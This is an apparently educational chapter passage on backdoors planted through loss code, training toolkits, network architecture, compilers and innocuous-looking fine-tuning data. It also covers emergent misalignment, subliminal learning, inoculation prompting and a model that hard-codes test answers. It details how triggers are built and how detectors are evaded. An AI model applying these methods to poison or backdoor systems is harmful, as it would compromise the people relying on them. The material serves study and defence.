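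Another weakness is that RNGGuard tests only 100 values at a time, while the same test needed at least 1,000 to detect several of Dahiya and colleagues' altered generators. It also gives a warning whenever a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so thousands of tests on an untampered run would produce dozens of false alarms. Counting the warnings over a whole run would help, since a tampered generator should produce more of them than an untampered one.

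## What can be done through training code, architecture or compiler?

The random number generator is a small part of the software the road-sign team trusts. The team also uses other people's code to compute the loss, copies someone else's network architecture, and runs the finished model through a compiler. An attacker who tampers with any of these doesn't need to change the photographs, labels or random numbers.

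### A loss function that makes its own poison

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who changes only the code that computes the loss, not the optimiser, hyperparameters or architecture. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code before training starts and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker does know the task, the general kind of data and the architectures a team might use.

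The code that computes the loss is a convenient place to hide an attack. Popular libraries contain many versions of it, because different tasks need different losses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automated tests in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contains), not its value. The value is hard to test because it varies with the hardware and the random numbers used.

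The altered code computes the usual loss on each batch of photographs. It also makes copies of the photographs, adds the trigger to them, gives them the label the attacker wants and computes a second loss on the copies. It then returns a weighted sum:

ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_hidden

The training program lowers this loss like any other, so the model learns both tasks. The poisoned photographs exist only in memory while the program processes a batch.

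The coefficients α₀ and α₁ are hard to choose. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model classifies ordinary signs poorly. The right balance depends on data and a model that the attacker cannot see, so the code works it out during training. It computes the gradient of each loss separately, then chooses the nonnegative coefficients, adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

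For example, a model might have two weights, with gradient (1, 0) for the main loss and (−1, 2) for the hidden loss. The two losses pull the first weight in opposite directions. Equal coefficients of ½ give a combined gradient of (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers the hidden loss but leaves the main loss unchanged. The shortest combination has coefficients of ¾ for the main loss and ¼ for the hidden loss, which gives (0.5, 0.5). A small step against that lowers both losses at the same rate.

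Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on several tasks. The table compares a clean model with an attacked one.

| Main task | Trigger and hidden task | Main accuracy, clean → attacked | Hidden-task accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern: answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects, existing network trained further | Single pixel: answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
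| Recognise objects, existing network trained further | Toy figure in the scene: answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read a two-digit number | Pixel pattern: multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | Single pixel: identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood": answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

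The object recognition models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack code drew crude green and yellow rectangles on the training images to represent the toy, and the researchers tested the model on photographs of the real toy that they took in a zoo.

When one pixel is dark, the face counter outputs a code for which of four chosen people is in the picture instead of a count. An attacker who sees only published attendance figures could then learn who was in the room, although the model identified people correctly only 62% of the time. In the film example, nobody has to tamper with the input. A reviewer can trigger the backdoor unknowingly by complaining that even Ed Wood, a director notorious for bad films, could have done better.

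Calculating the coefficients during training helped less than the argument for it might suggest. In a version of the digit test that combined adding and multiplying, fixed equal coefficients gave 94.5% accuracy on the main task and 93% to 94% on the hidden ones, while calculated coefficients gave 96.0% and about 95%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the gap on the main task as at least three points, but it is 1.6 points in their own figures. Still, a blind attacker cannot know beforehand that equal coefficients will work well enough.

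### Detectors and a signed graph

The altered code can also add a third loss that trains the model to evade a particular detector. Against Neural Cleanse, which searches for small triggers, the loss trains the model to resist small changes other than the attacker's own. Neural Cleanse then found nothing suspicious, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points. A similar loss defeated SentiNet, which identifies the part of an image that a model relies on most, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

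Some defences limit the size of each gradient and add noise to it. They rely on poisoned examples being rare enough for the limit to suppress their influence. In one test, with settings strong enough to stop a backdoor planted by poisoning 1% of the training data, the blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 66%. The hidden loss was present in every batch, so it was not rare. Someone who could only contribute photographs would need to supply a large share of the training data to achieve the same result. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov claim that their attack can evade any known defence, but they made that claim in 2020 and based it on one example from each of three families of defence.

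The attack slows training because every extra loss takes extra passes through the network. The code can hide some of the slowdown by attacking only after the loss has levelled off, or by attacking one batch in ten and replacing half the examples in it. A user would notice the remaining delay only if they knew how long training should take on their hardware without the attack.

The defence that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose also relies on the extra passes. A framework such as PyTorch records every operation that leads to the loss in a computational graph, which it uses to calculate gradients. A hidden loss adds branches to this graph, so an expert would inspect and sign the graph of an honest run once. The training program would then compare its graph with the signed copy at every step, because the attack works even if it acts on only some batches.

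This defence assumes that the attacker has changed only the loss code and that nobody can alter the signed graph. It would also miss an attack that passes altered numbers through unaltered operations, because the graph records only the operations. Certified robustness, the noise-based guarantee described earlier, is another option, but it covers only small changes to an input, and adding a toy to a scene or a name to a review is too large a change for it to cover.

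Auditing the data would not help the team, because the altered loss code would plant the backdoor even if the team had taken every photograph itself with secure cameras. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention images from such cameras as a case in which data poisoning is not feasible. Repeating the training on another provider's machines can expose a dishonest provider, but it would reproduce the backdoor if both providers ran the same code.

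### Who reads the training code?

As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say, anyone who reviews the loss code carefully could find this attack, so protection depends on whether people do review it.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) tests a tampered training toolkit that steals data. Its setup function writes some of the private training images into the model's weights and prevents training from changing those weights. Anyone who later obtains the model can recover the images. The attack suits places such as secure research environments, which let trained models be exported but not their training data. With 100 hidden images, the recovered copies were nearly identical to the originals, and in the default setting accuracy fell by about 0.2 points. Compressing the model or training it further blurred the images, but the people in them remained recognisable. The toolkit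 adds no loss term, so a signed computational graph would probably not expose it.

The user study involved 30 final-year software engineering students taking a course in information security applications. They knew Python and had taken a basic AI course, but were not security experts. For their term project, they had to train a classifier to pick out one target person from a large set of images. The researchers supplied the code, and grades depended mainly on how well the classifier performed. The malicious code was in a file of helper functions, inside a function that appeared to set the starting weights.

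Five students (16.7%) tried to inspect the code, and one (3.3%) identified the malicious logic with the help of a code-review tool based on a language model. Kim and colleagues give a headline figure of 93.3%, or 28 students, but define it differently in different places. In the abstract it is the share who failed to detect the attack, in the results the share who ran the code without examining or changing it, and in the appendix the share who submitted the resulting model. Only the appendix's definition is consistent with the other numbers, because if one student found the attack, 29 did not, and if five tried to inspect the code, at most 25 ran it unexamined.

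Students have good reason to trust code that comes with their coursework, and these students were graded on accuracy. The study also had no comparison group, such as professional engineers or students who had been warned. Kim and colleagues accept that the findings may not apply to practitioners in general. The study does support the narrower point that people with a deadline rarely look inside a pipeline that runs and gives a good score. The one success suggests that an automated review would be an easy precaution, though it is a single case.

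Attackers can also exploit the code that comes with many language models. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a company downloads a model, trains it further offline on private data, and then offers it to customers. The company controls the data and the training program but has to run the publisher's code to load the model. In the attack, that code searches the training text for secrets such as access keys and identity numbers and makes the model memorise them, without adding to the loss that the company monitors. After deployment, the attacker retrieves the secrets by querying the model. Li and colleagues report recovering over 98% of them exactly in their default setting.

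They also found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, require users to run code supplied with the model. They cite a larger study that counted more than 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms. None of the platforms isolates the code from the rest of the user's machine. These figures show how widespread the exposure is, not how many models are malicious.

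### A trigger in the network's structure

Suppose the team downloads a network but keeps only its design. It sets new random weights, writes its own training program and trains on photographs it has checked. This would remove a backdoor stored in the weights, but the trigger may be part of the design.

Some operations in a network, such as taking an average or a maximum, have no weights for training to adjust. An attacker can build a small detector entirely from these operations and connect it to a layer near the network's output. For instance, the detector might output zero on ordinary photographs, but a number large enough to override the rest of the network when part of the image alternates between light and dark like a checkerboard. If the network gives "stop" a score of 6 and "speed limit 100" a score of 1, and the detector adds 20 to the second score, the network outputs "speed limit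 100".

Training cannot undo this, because it only changes weights and the branch has none. The rest of the network doesn't learn to compensate for the branch either, because the branch contributes zero on every clean photograph and so has no effect on the loss.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys the research on such attacks. It credits the idea to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, who added a checkerboard branch of this kind to variants of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that the backdoor survived full retraining. The survey also reports a controlled comparison by Langford and colleagues, who reset every weight in a network and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. Afterwards, the architectural trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, while a standard backdoor planted with poisoned data worked less than 2% of the time.

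Retraining from scratch on clean data is about the most thorough repair for a poisoned model, but it does almost nothing against a backdoor built into a branch of the architecture. Removing the branch takes much less compute and works much better. According to the survey, it cut the success rate of Bober-Irizar and colleagues' trigger from 100% to 2% and left ordinary accuracy intact. The defence therefore depends on finding the branch, and anyone with white-box access can inspect the complete list of operations.

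In a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a branch added to a network. A program can compare the delivered network with the intended design, but the team needs a trustworthy copy of that design, which it may not have if an automated search chose the architecture. Pang and colleagues tampered with the score that such a search maximises, so that designs with a dormant shortcut scored higher. The intended design then contained the shortcut itself, so the comparison would not reveal it.

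An attacker can also spread the detector over several layers so that no single part looks odd, or build it into operations the network needs, so that removing it may damage the model. The most worrying variant in the survey, from Küchler and colleagues, affects services that process several users' requests in one batch. A few added connections between the inputs let one user read or change another user's results. Testing one input at a time would not reveal this.

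### Reported cases in public models

Childress and colleagues argue that architectural backdoors have already appeared outside the laboratory. Their main evidence comes from Guardian, a scanner that the security company Protect AI runs on Hugging Face. In its first six months, Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. The survey's introduction describes all of these findings as structures resembling architectural backdoors. A later passage quotes the company as saying that new detectors had "identified additional architectural backdoors", which suggests that the total also includes other problems.

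The survey is also inconsistent about how serious these findings are. In one section, Childress and colleagues call the flagged models suspicious and note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the models' dormant branches. In another, they call Protect AI's findings the first confirmed examples of backdoors inserted during model export. The cautious description fits the evidence better, since Guardian labels the survey's best-known example, a file named SoccerTwos.onnx, "suspicious".

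Other entries in the survey's list of real incidents do not establish that an attacker has used an architectural backdoor against anyone. The malicious PyTorch dependency of December 2022 was an attack on ordinary software and did not involve a network's structure. The list also includes structural backdoors from TrojAI, a US government benchmark programme whose organisers supply backdoored models so that researchers can test detectors on them. There is firmer evidence that 269 public models leaked information between inputs in the same batch, but Küchler and colleagues traced this to misuse of a standard operation, so it looks like a mistake by developers.

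### Rounding errors that switch a backdoor on

Clifford and colleagues' ImpNet relies on a malicious compiler, but *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use an unmodified official compiler.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Compilers often reorder calculations to make a model faster. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the compiler turned ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are algebraically equal, but a computer may round their results differently.

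Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card, and ran 100 test images through each version. The compiled models' outputs always differed from the source model's, but by less than a millionth, and no predicted label changed. This shows only that the versions give the same labels on the images tested, although a developer could reasonably conclude from it that compilation is harmless.

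The attacker publishes a model that others download, check and compile. Suppose a unit early in the network computes at most 5 for ordinary images. The attacker designs a trigger, a small patch in the corner of the image, that raises the value to about 8. Because of differences in rounding, the source model computes 8.000001 for an image with the patch, and the compiled model computes 8.000003. The attacker sets the unit's threshold to 8.000002. The unit now outputs zero for every image in the source model, but in the compiled model it outputs a tiny positive number when the patch is present. The attacker trains the later layers so that this tiny output determines the model's answer. Compilers are publicly available, so the attacker can measure the rounding differences before publishing the model.

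Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six image classifiers, using the same three compilers (the Torch compiler, Apache TVM and OnnxRuntime) and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, images with the patch received the attacker's chosen label about as often as by chance, and four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the patch almost always worked. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 100%, but in the detailed results only 20 of the 36 combinations of classifier, compiler and hardware reached exactly 100%. Twelve were between 99.88% and 99.99%, and four, all involving the same network, were just under 97%. On images without the patch, the uncompiled and compiled models gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time.

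The attacked models were up to about three points less accurate than clean ones, but someone who downloads a model usually has no clean version to compare it with. The method also worked on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that classify text and program code. For one classifier, Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold so that the patch worked 99.8% of the time with the Torch compiler on the graphics card and did no better than chance in the five other settings. A team that compiled this model for an ordinary processor and tested it would see no sign of the backdoor, even if it knew the trigger.

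The attack often works less well when the victim uses a different compiler from the one the model was prepared for, so an attacker who cannot guess the victim's setup risks failure. It was also less successful with 64-bit numbers, which have smaller rounding errors, than with the 32-bit numbers most models use. The threshold has to be within about a millionth of a value that the first layers compute. If the road-sign team trained the downloaded model further on its own photographs, it would probably shift that value by much more than that and could accidentally disable the trigger. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the team only checks the model and compiles it.

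### Disagreements that nobody planned

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, one of which had more than 220 million downloads. They had no part in training these models, so they looked for inputs on which compilation alone changes the answer. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so if the top two scores are 4.2000001 and 4.2000000, a rounding difference of a millionth can swap them. Chen and colleagues adjusted inputs until the top two scores were almost equal, checked whether the compiled model gave a different answer, and then removed any part of the input not needed for the change. They call what remained a natural trigger, and they found one for 31 of the 100 models.

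A natural trigger is much weaker than a planted one. The search for natural triggers starts from inputs near the source model's border between two classes, and any classifier has such inputs. In the planted attack, a patch changes a confident "stop" prediction to whatever the attacker chose. The 31 models are therefore good evidence that popular models and their compiled versions disagree on some inputs, but much weaker evidence that someone could use the disagreement to force a particular answer on ordinary photographs.

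The road-sign team can catch some of these disagreements by running its test set through the compiled model on the car's computer instead of relying on the source model's score. This would also expose a compiler fault that affects ordinary signs. A planted trigger, such as the yellow note on the stop sign, would still go undetected.

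## Can harmless-looking examples exploit the way a model generalises?

The attackers in the previous section had to get tampered code or models to their victims. Someone who can only contribute training examples may still do harm with accurate, inoffensive ones by predicting how a model will generalise from them. Researchers have mostly shown this with large language models. Companies often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of a particular task. Many patterns learned in pretraining could fit so few examples, and the model's inductive bias determines which it adopts.

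### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird with one of roughly 200 names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. Afterwards, the model often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in that century, for example citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Models fine-tuned on current bird names did not do this, so the cause was the age of the names, not the topic.

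The examples fit a narrow rule (use old names for birds) and a broad one (write like someone from the nineteenth century) equally well. But in the model's earlier training data, those names appeared mostly in old books, so a general shift towards the style and beliefs of such books may have been easier to learn than a special rule for birds.

The same tendency can make a model dangerous. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography but are harmless one by one, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. The 90 questions all carry the same unusual formatting instruction. They make up about 3% of the training set, and the rest is 3,000 ordinary requests and maths problems with the model's own answers. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 normally behaved as before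 and called itself ChatGPT. When a question included the formatting instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 11% of a standard set of questions on other subjects.

Bayes' rule shows why reading the answers one at a time does not help. Suppose each answer is twice as likely to come from Hitler as from anybody else. One answer is weak evidence, but 20 independent ones multiply the odds by about a million. Training a neural network on all 90 answers adds up their small effects in a similar way, although the network does not calculate these odds explicitly.

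The model could also portray Hitler before the attacker did anything. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks more directly at whether such characters exist before fine-tuning, using a related effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had earlier reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it hostile and deceptive in conversations unrelated to programming. The 2026 paper identifies a few directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and correspond to a kind of character. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

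### A trigger that never appears in training

To plant the yellow note backdoor, the attacker had to put yellow notes in the training photographs. The training data in the Hitler experiment also contain the trigger, a formatting instruction. Betley and colleagues went further with what they call an inductive backdoor, in which the model infers both the trigger and the bad behaviour.

Betley and colleagues used the Terminator films. In the first, set in 1984, a machine arrives from the future to kill someone. In the sequels, set in later years, a machine of the same kind protects people. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the protective machine's goals, with prompts that gave the years of the sequels. All the examples showed good behaviour. When they told the fine-tuned model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of what they had trained it to do.

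The model could learn this behaviour because the examples match a story it already knew. A benevolent machine in one particular year might be a coincidence, but several such years match the series, which also specifies what happens in 1984. The fine-tuning data therefore only have to make the model continue a familiar pattern that includes the missing case. An auditor who searched the data for a suspicious phrase paired with harmful answers would find neither, and testing the model on the years in the data would also give a clean result.

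This gives the attacker less freedom than an ordinary backdoor. The attacker needs a pattern that the model has already learned and that has a harmful continuation, and the model might instead learn the simpler lesson of being protective in every year. Someone who wanted the road-sign classifier to misread signs with a yellow note on them would have no such pattern to exploit.

Models can also extend a trigger beyond anything in the training data without anyone planning it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, the 20% of recipes that used fish contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to questions about boredom on a road trip or making money quickly. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, and when they asked about making money in the maritime industry,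 4.3% were. The training data had no questions about trips or careers. These rates are low, and the poisonous recipes were openly harmful, but the model had extended the trigger from recipes with fish to questions about fishing and maritime work.

Betley and colleagues did not test a realistic poisoning attack or any defences. An attacker might control only a tiny part of a large and varied collection of training examples, and the other examples could push the model towards different characters. The form of the text may also matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the passages most closely linked to misaligned characters and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial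 questions and answers based on the same content did. This suggests that posting sinister stories on the web is a less promising attack than contributing to a fine-tuning set.

### Data that would pass for ordinary

A list of obsolete bird names is odd enough that a careful engineer might question it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used material closer to what companies train on. Their datasets had between 50 and 200 examples on subjects such as economics, musical taste and workplace policy. Most contained only factually defensible statements, and the datasets passed automated moderation.

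After training on 200 dry, academic answers that leaned right on economics, GPT-4.1 moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday preferences. Training on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to questions about things like jigsaw puzzles barely changed, so fine-tuning had not altered its answers on every topic. The researchers also asked eight open questions about each model's views on particular groups of people. The original model never gave an extreme answer, but the model trained on right-leaning economics did so 28% of the time. A model trained on 100 conversations by someone with conservative, working-class tastes in music did so 51% of the time.

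Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt without training it. Its answers shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but much less. The model therefore already associated these opinions with one another, and fine-tuning strengthened the association. In one of the controls, models trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so a dataset that its writers consider neutral may not be neutral for a particular model.

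In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search for such data. One of their methods writes descriptions of possible datasets, generates about 150 examples from each, fine-tunes a small model on them and tests it for an unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. It then makes small changes to the most successful descriptions and repeats the process. Other language models judge whether the examples look like normal training material and whether the side effect is hard to guess. With this and three other methods, Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours.

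A dataset could count towards that total with only a modest effect. The behaviour had to appear in at least three of the test answers, and more often than the upper end of the original model's 95% confidence interval. Although the search used a model with only 1.7 billion weights, many of the datasets also worked on models of other sizes and families, so an attacker may not need access to the victim's model. Such side effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills made the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest.

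### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

People could in principle read all of these examples and guess what they have in common. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up a trait from examples that show a reader no sign of it. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When the animal was the owl, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano named it as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, compared with 12% before training. Lists from a misaligned teacher could make a student misaligned too.

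The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not start from the same weights. A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why shared weights matter. It has two outputs: a number, w₁ + w₂, and an owl-preference score, 3w₁. Training the teacher to favour owls raises its w₁ by 0.1, which raises its owl score by 0.3 and its number by 0.1. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and trains only to match the teacher's number, which is 0.1 higher than its own. If the loss is half the squared difference and the learning rate is 0.5, one step raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. Its number now matches the teacher's, and its owl score has risen by 0.15, although it was not trained on anything about owls.

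More generally, let Δ_T be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights and J the gradient of the imitated output with respect to those weights. The student's step is then approximately Δ_S = η(J·Δ_T)J, which gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η (J·Δ_T)²

The right-hand side is a square and cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever output it imitates. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its J differs and the right-hand side is no longer a square. The same numbers could then increase or decrease its preference for owls. The proof does not establish how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps on a real model.

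*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains more simply what passes between large models. The teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in one direction, and the student learns the same shift. When the researchers pushed a teacher in this direction and trained a student on the numbers it generated, the student named the target animal about 20 times as often. When they removed the direction while the teacher generated the numbers, the student did not acquire the preference for the animal.

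### How well it replicates

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, from which they took 10,000 that passed the filter. As a control, they trained other students on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Nobody yet knows why Ministral resisted it.

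The results also varied by trait, with preferences for politicians passing on more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students mentioned Donald Trump in 78% of completions after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, and in about 0.06% after training on the control numbers. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control students did. After the animal training, many of Qwen's answers were also no longer clean one-word replies, so the training had changed more than the model's favourite animal.

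Chess openings and continuations also carried the trait, though less well than numbers. Lists of one-digit numbers strengthened the effect, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to weaken it because they leave less room for a hidden signal. The effect may be stronger because a signal spread over ten digits affects each one more than a signal spread over a thousand numbers does.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, such as an animal or a colour. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait, so a student can inherit something cruder than an opinion. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with paraphrases of normal text and filtered out any reference to the trait. Two of the five traits still transferred strongly, two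 weakly and one not at all. That study tested only GPT-4.1 nano, and slight differences in meaning may have survived the filtering.

To use subliminal learning, an attacker would need the victim to train on text from a model related to the victim's own. This is plausible when a company fine-tunes a public model on data that someone else generated with the same model. The attack would be much less useful against a company that trained its own model from scratch and kept the weights private.

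### Changing the lesson without changing the answers

A defence called inoculation prompting gives the clearest evidence that the model's expectations matter. Two groups described it in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the resulting model almost never answered in Spanish at test time without that instruction, but it still often used capitals.

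Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model more when an example is surprising. Language models usually train on the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text. The gradient with respect to the score for that piece has size 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the gradient has size 0.99 and pushes the model hard towards Spanish. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the gradient has size only 0.1. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

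The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Tan and colleagues also tested a backdoor, using 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. An instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token made the backdoor largely ineffective. The defender did not need to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned. Instructions that did not mention any kind of trigger were much less effective, so the defender still had to guess what kind of attack to expect.

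Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model only on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to one visible test. When the training prompts asked for such programs, two of the four wordings tried produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. In four of five cases, instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, small changes in wording could matter. In another test, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

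Inoculation may also conceal the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data and trained ten models. In nine of them, the persona almost vanished in tests without an instruction, even with the unusual formatting. When the instruction was restored, the models gave Hitler as their name almost every time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Some did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The defence had replaced one trigger with several related ones that the developers had not chosen. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a further objection, that a fixed training instruction can make any trait depend on that instruction, so part of the improvement may come from testing without it. Wichers and colleagues' unrelated instructions suggest that this is not the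 whole explanation, since they would have produced the same difference between training and testing.

Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code included a version of the training data in which users asked for the flawed programs for a security course. The broad misalignment seemed to disappear, although the training answers were the same. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on this version still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

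### An attack on the data or on the learner?

These are data attacks in terms of access, since the attacker only contributes text, but the text's effect depends heavily on the model that trains on it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

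Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did without the teacher. They generated uniform random numbers, estimated how much training on each one would push a model towards a chosen favourite animal, and trained a fresh copy while leaving some of the unhelpful numbers out of the loss. This changed the model's stated favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between random seeds and data orders for the same model, so the number 713 cannot be "pro-elephant" on its own. Long and Paulo describe the work as a preliminary note and do not know why the method works. An attacker would need control of the loss to use this exact method, which makes it a training-level attack.

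Defenders can change how a model is trained as well as the data it is trained on. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that common changes to hyperparameters and regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated solutions) generally reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour only if the model also learned less of the intended task. Updating only the final three layers, however, could preserve the task without that spread. A company's fine-tuning method is therefore part of its defence, and an attacker with access to the training process could tamper with it.

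### What a content filter could catch

A filter that judges each example separately is unlikely to catch the biographical facts or the economics answers, since no single one breaks a rule. Checking the examples together is more promising. Anyone who read the 90 biographical answers together might well recognise Hitler, and their shared formatting instruction makes them easy to group even among 3,000 other examples. An attacker could avoid such an obvious marker, but the model would then be more likely to show the persona in normal use.

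Ye and colleagues tested how well readers can predict side effects from whole datasets. On 64 datasets of varying difficulty, machine learning researchers chose the right behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model reached 86%, so an automated review before training could be worthwhile even though people do badly at it. However, the reviewers chose from a list of behaviours, whereas a company screening real data would not know which side effect to look for. The researchers had also searched for datasets that fool such reviewers. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also found it feasible to predict many cases of broad misalignment before training, but it tested mainly on sets of 1,000 examples and concluded that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

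Filters have much less to detect in subliminal learning. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written by a teacher with a preference from control lists. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lists must differ, because the student picks up the preference, but the difference may be detectable only by a model with weights like the teacher's. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that use the model itself to trace the unwanted trait back to particular examples, and found them unreliable. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that inspect or clean the data, some of them with full knowledge of the attack, and found that the poisoning could survive.

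A record of where the data came from would help more with this kind of attack. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against backdoors, subliminal learning works only if both models derive from the same base. A company that knew which model had written its training text could refuse text from models closely related to its own. It could not identify that text by inspecting the number lists.

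## Can tampering with training leave a backdoor that nobody can detect?

Chen and colleagues' compiler backdoor evaded four detectors, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to evade particular ones. Neither result rules out a better detector. Cryptographers can sometimes make a stronger claim about a code by proving that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of proof to backdoors.

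### A bank that outsources its loan classifier

In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The inputs are the customer's name, age, income, address and the amount requested. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on past applications that Snoogle has never seen. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and it sells this service to customers. As with the yellow notes on stop signs, the bank's test does not reveal the backdoor.

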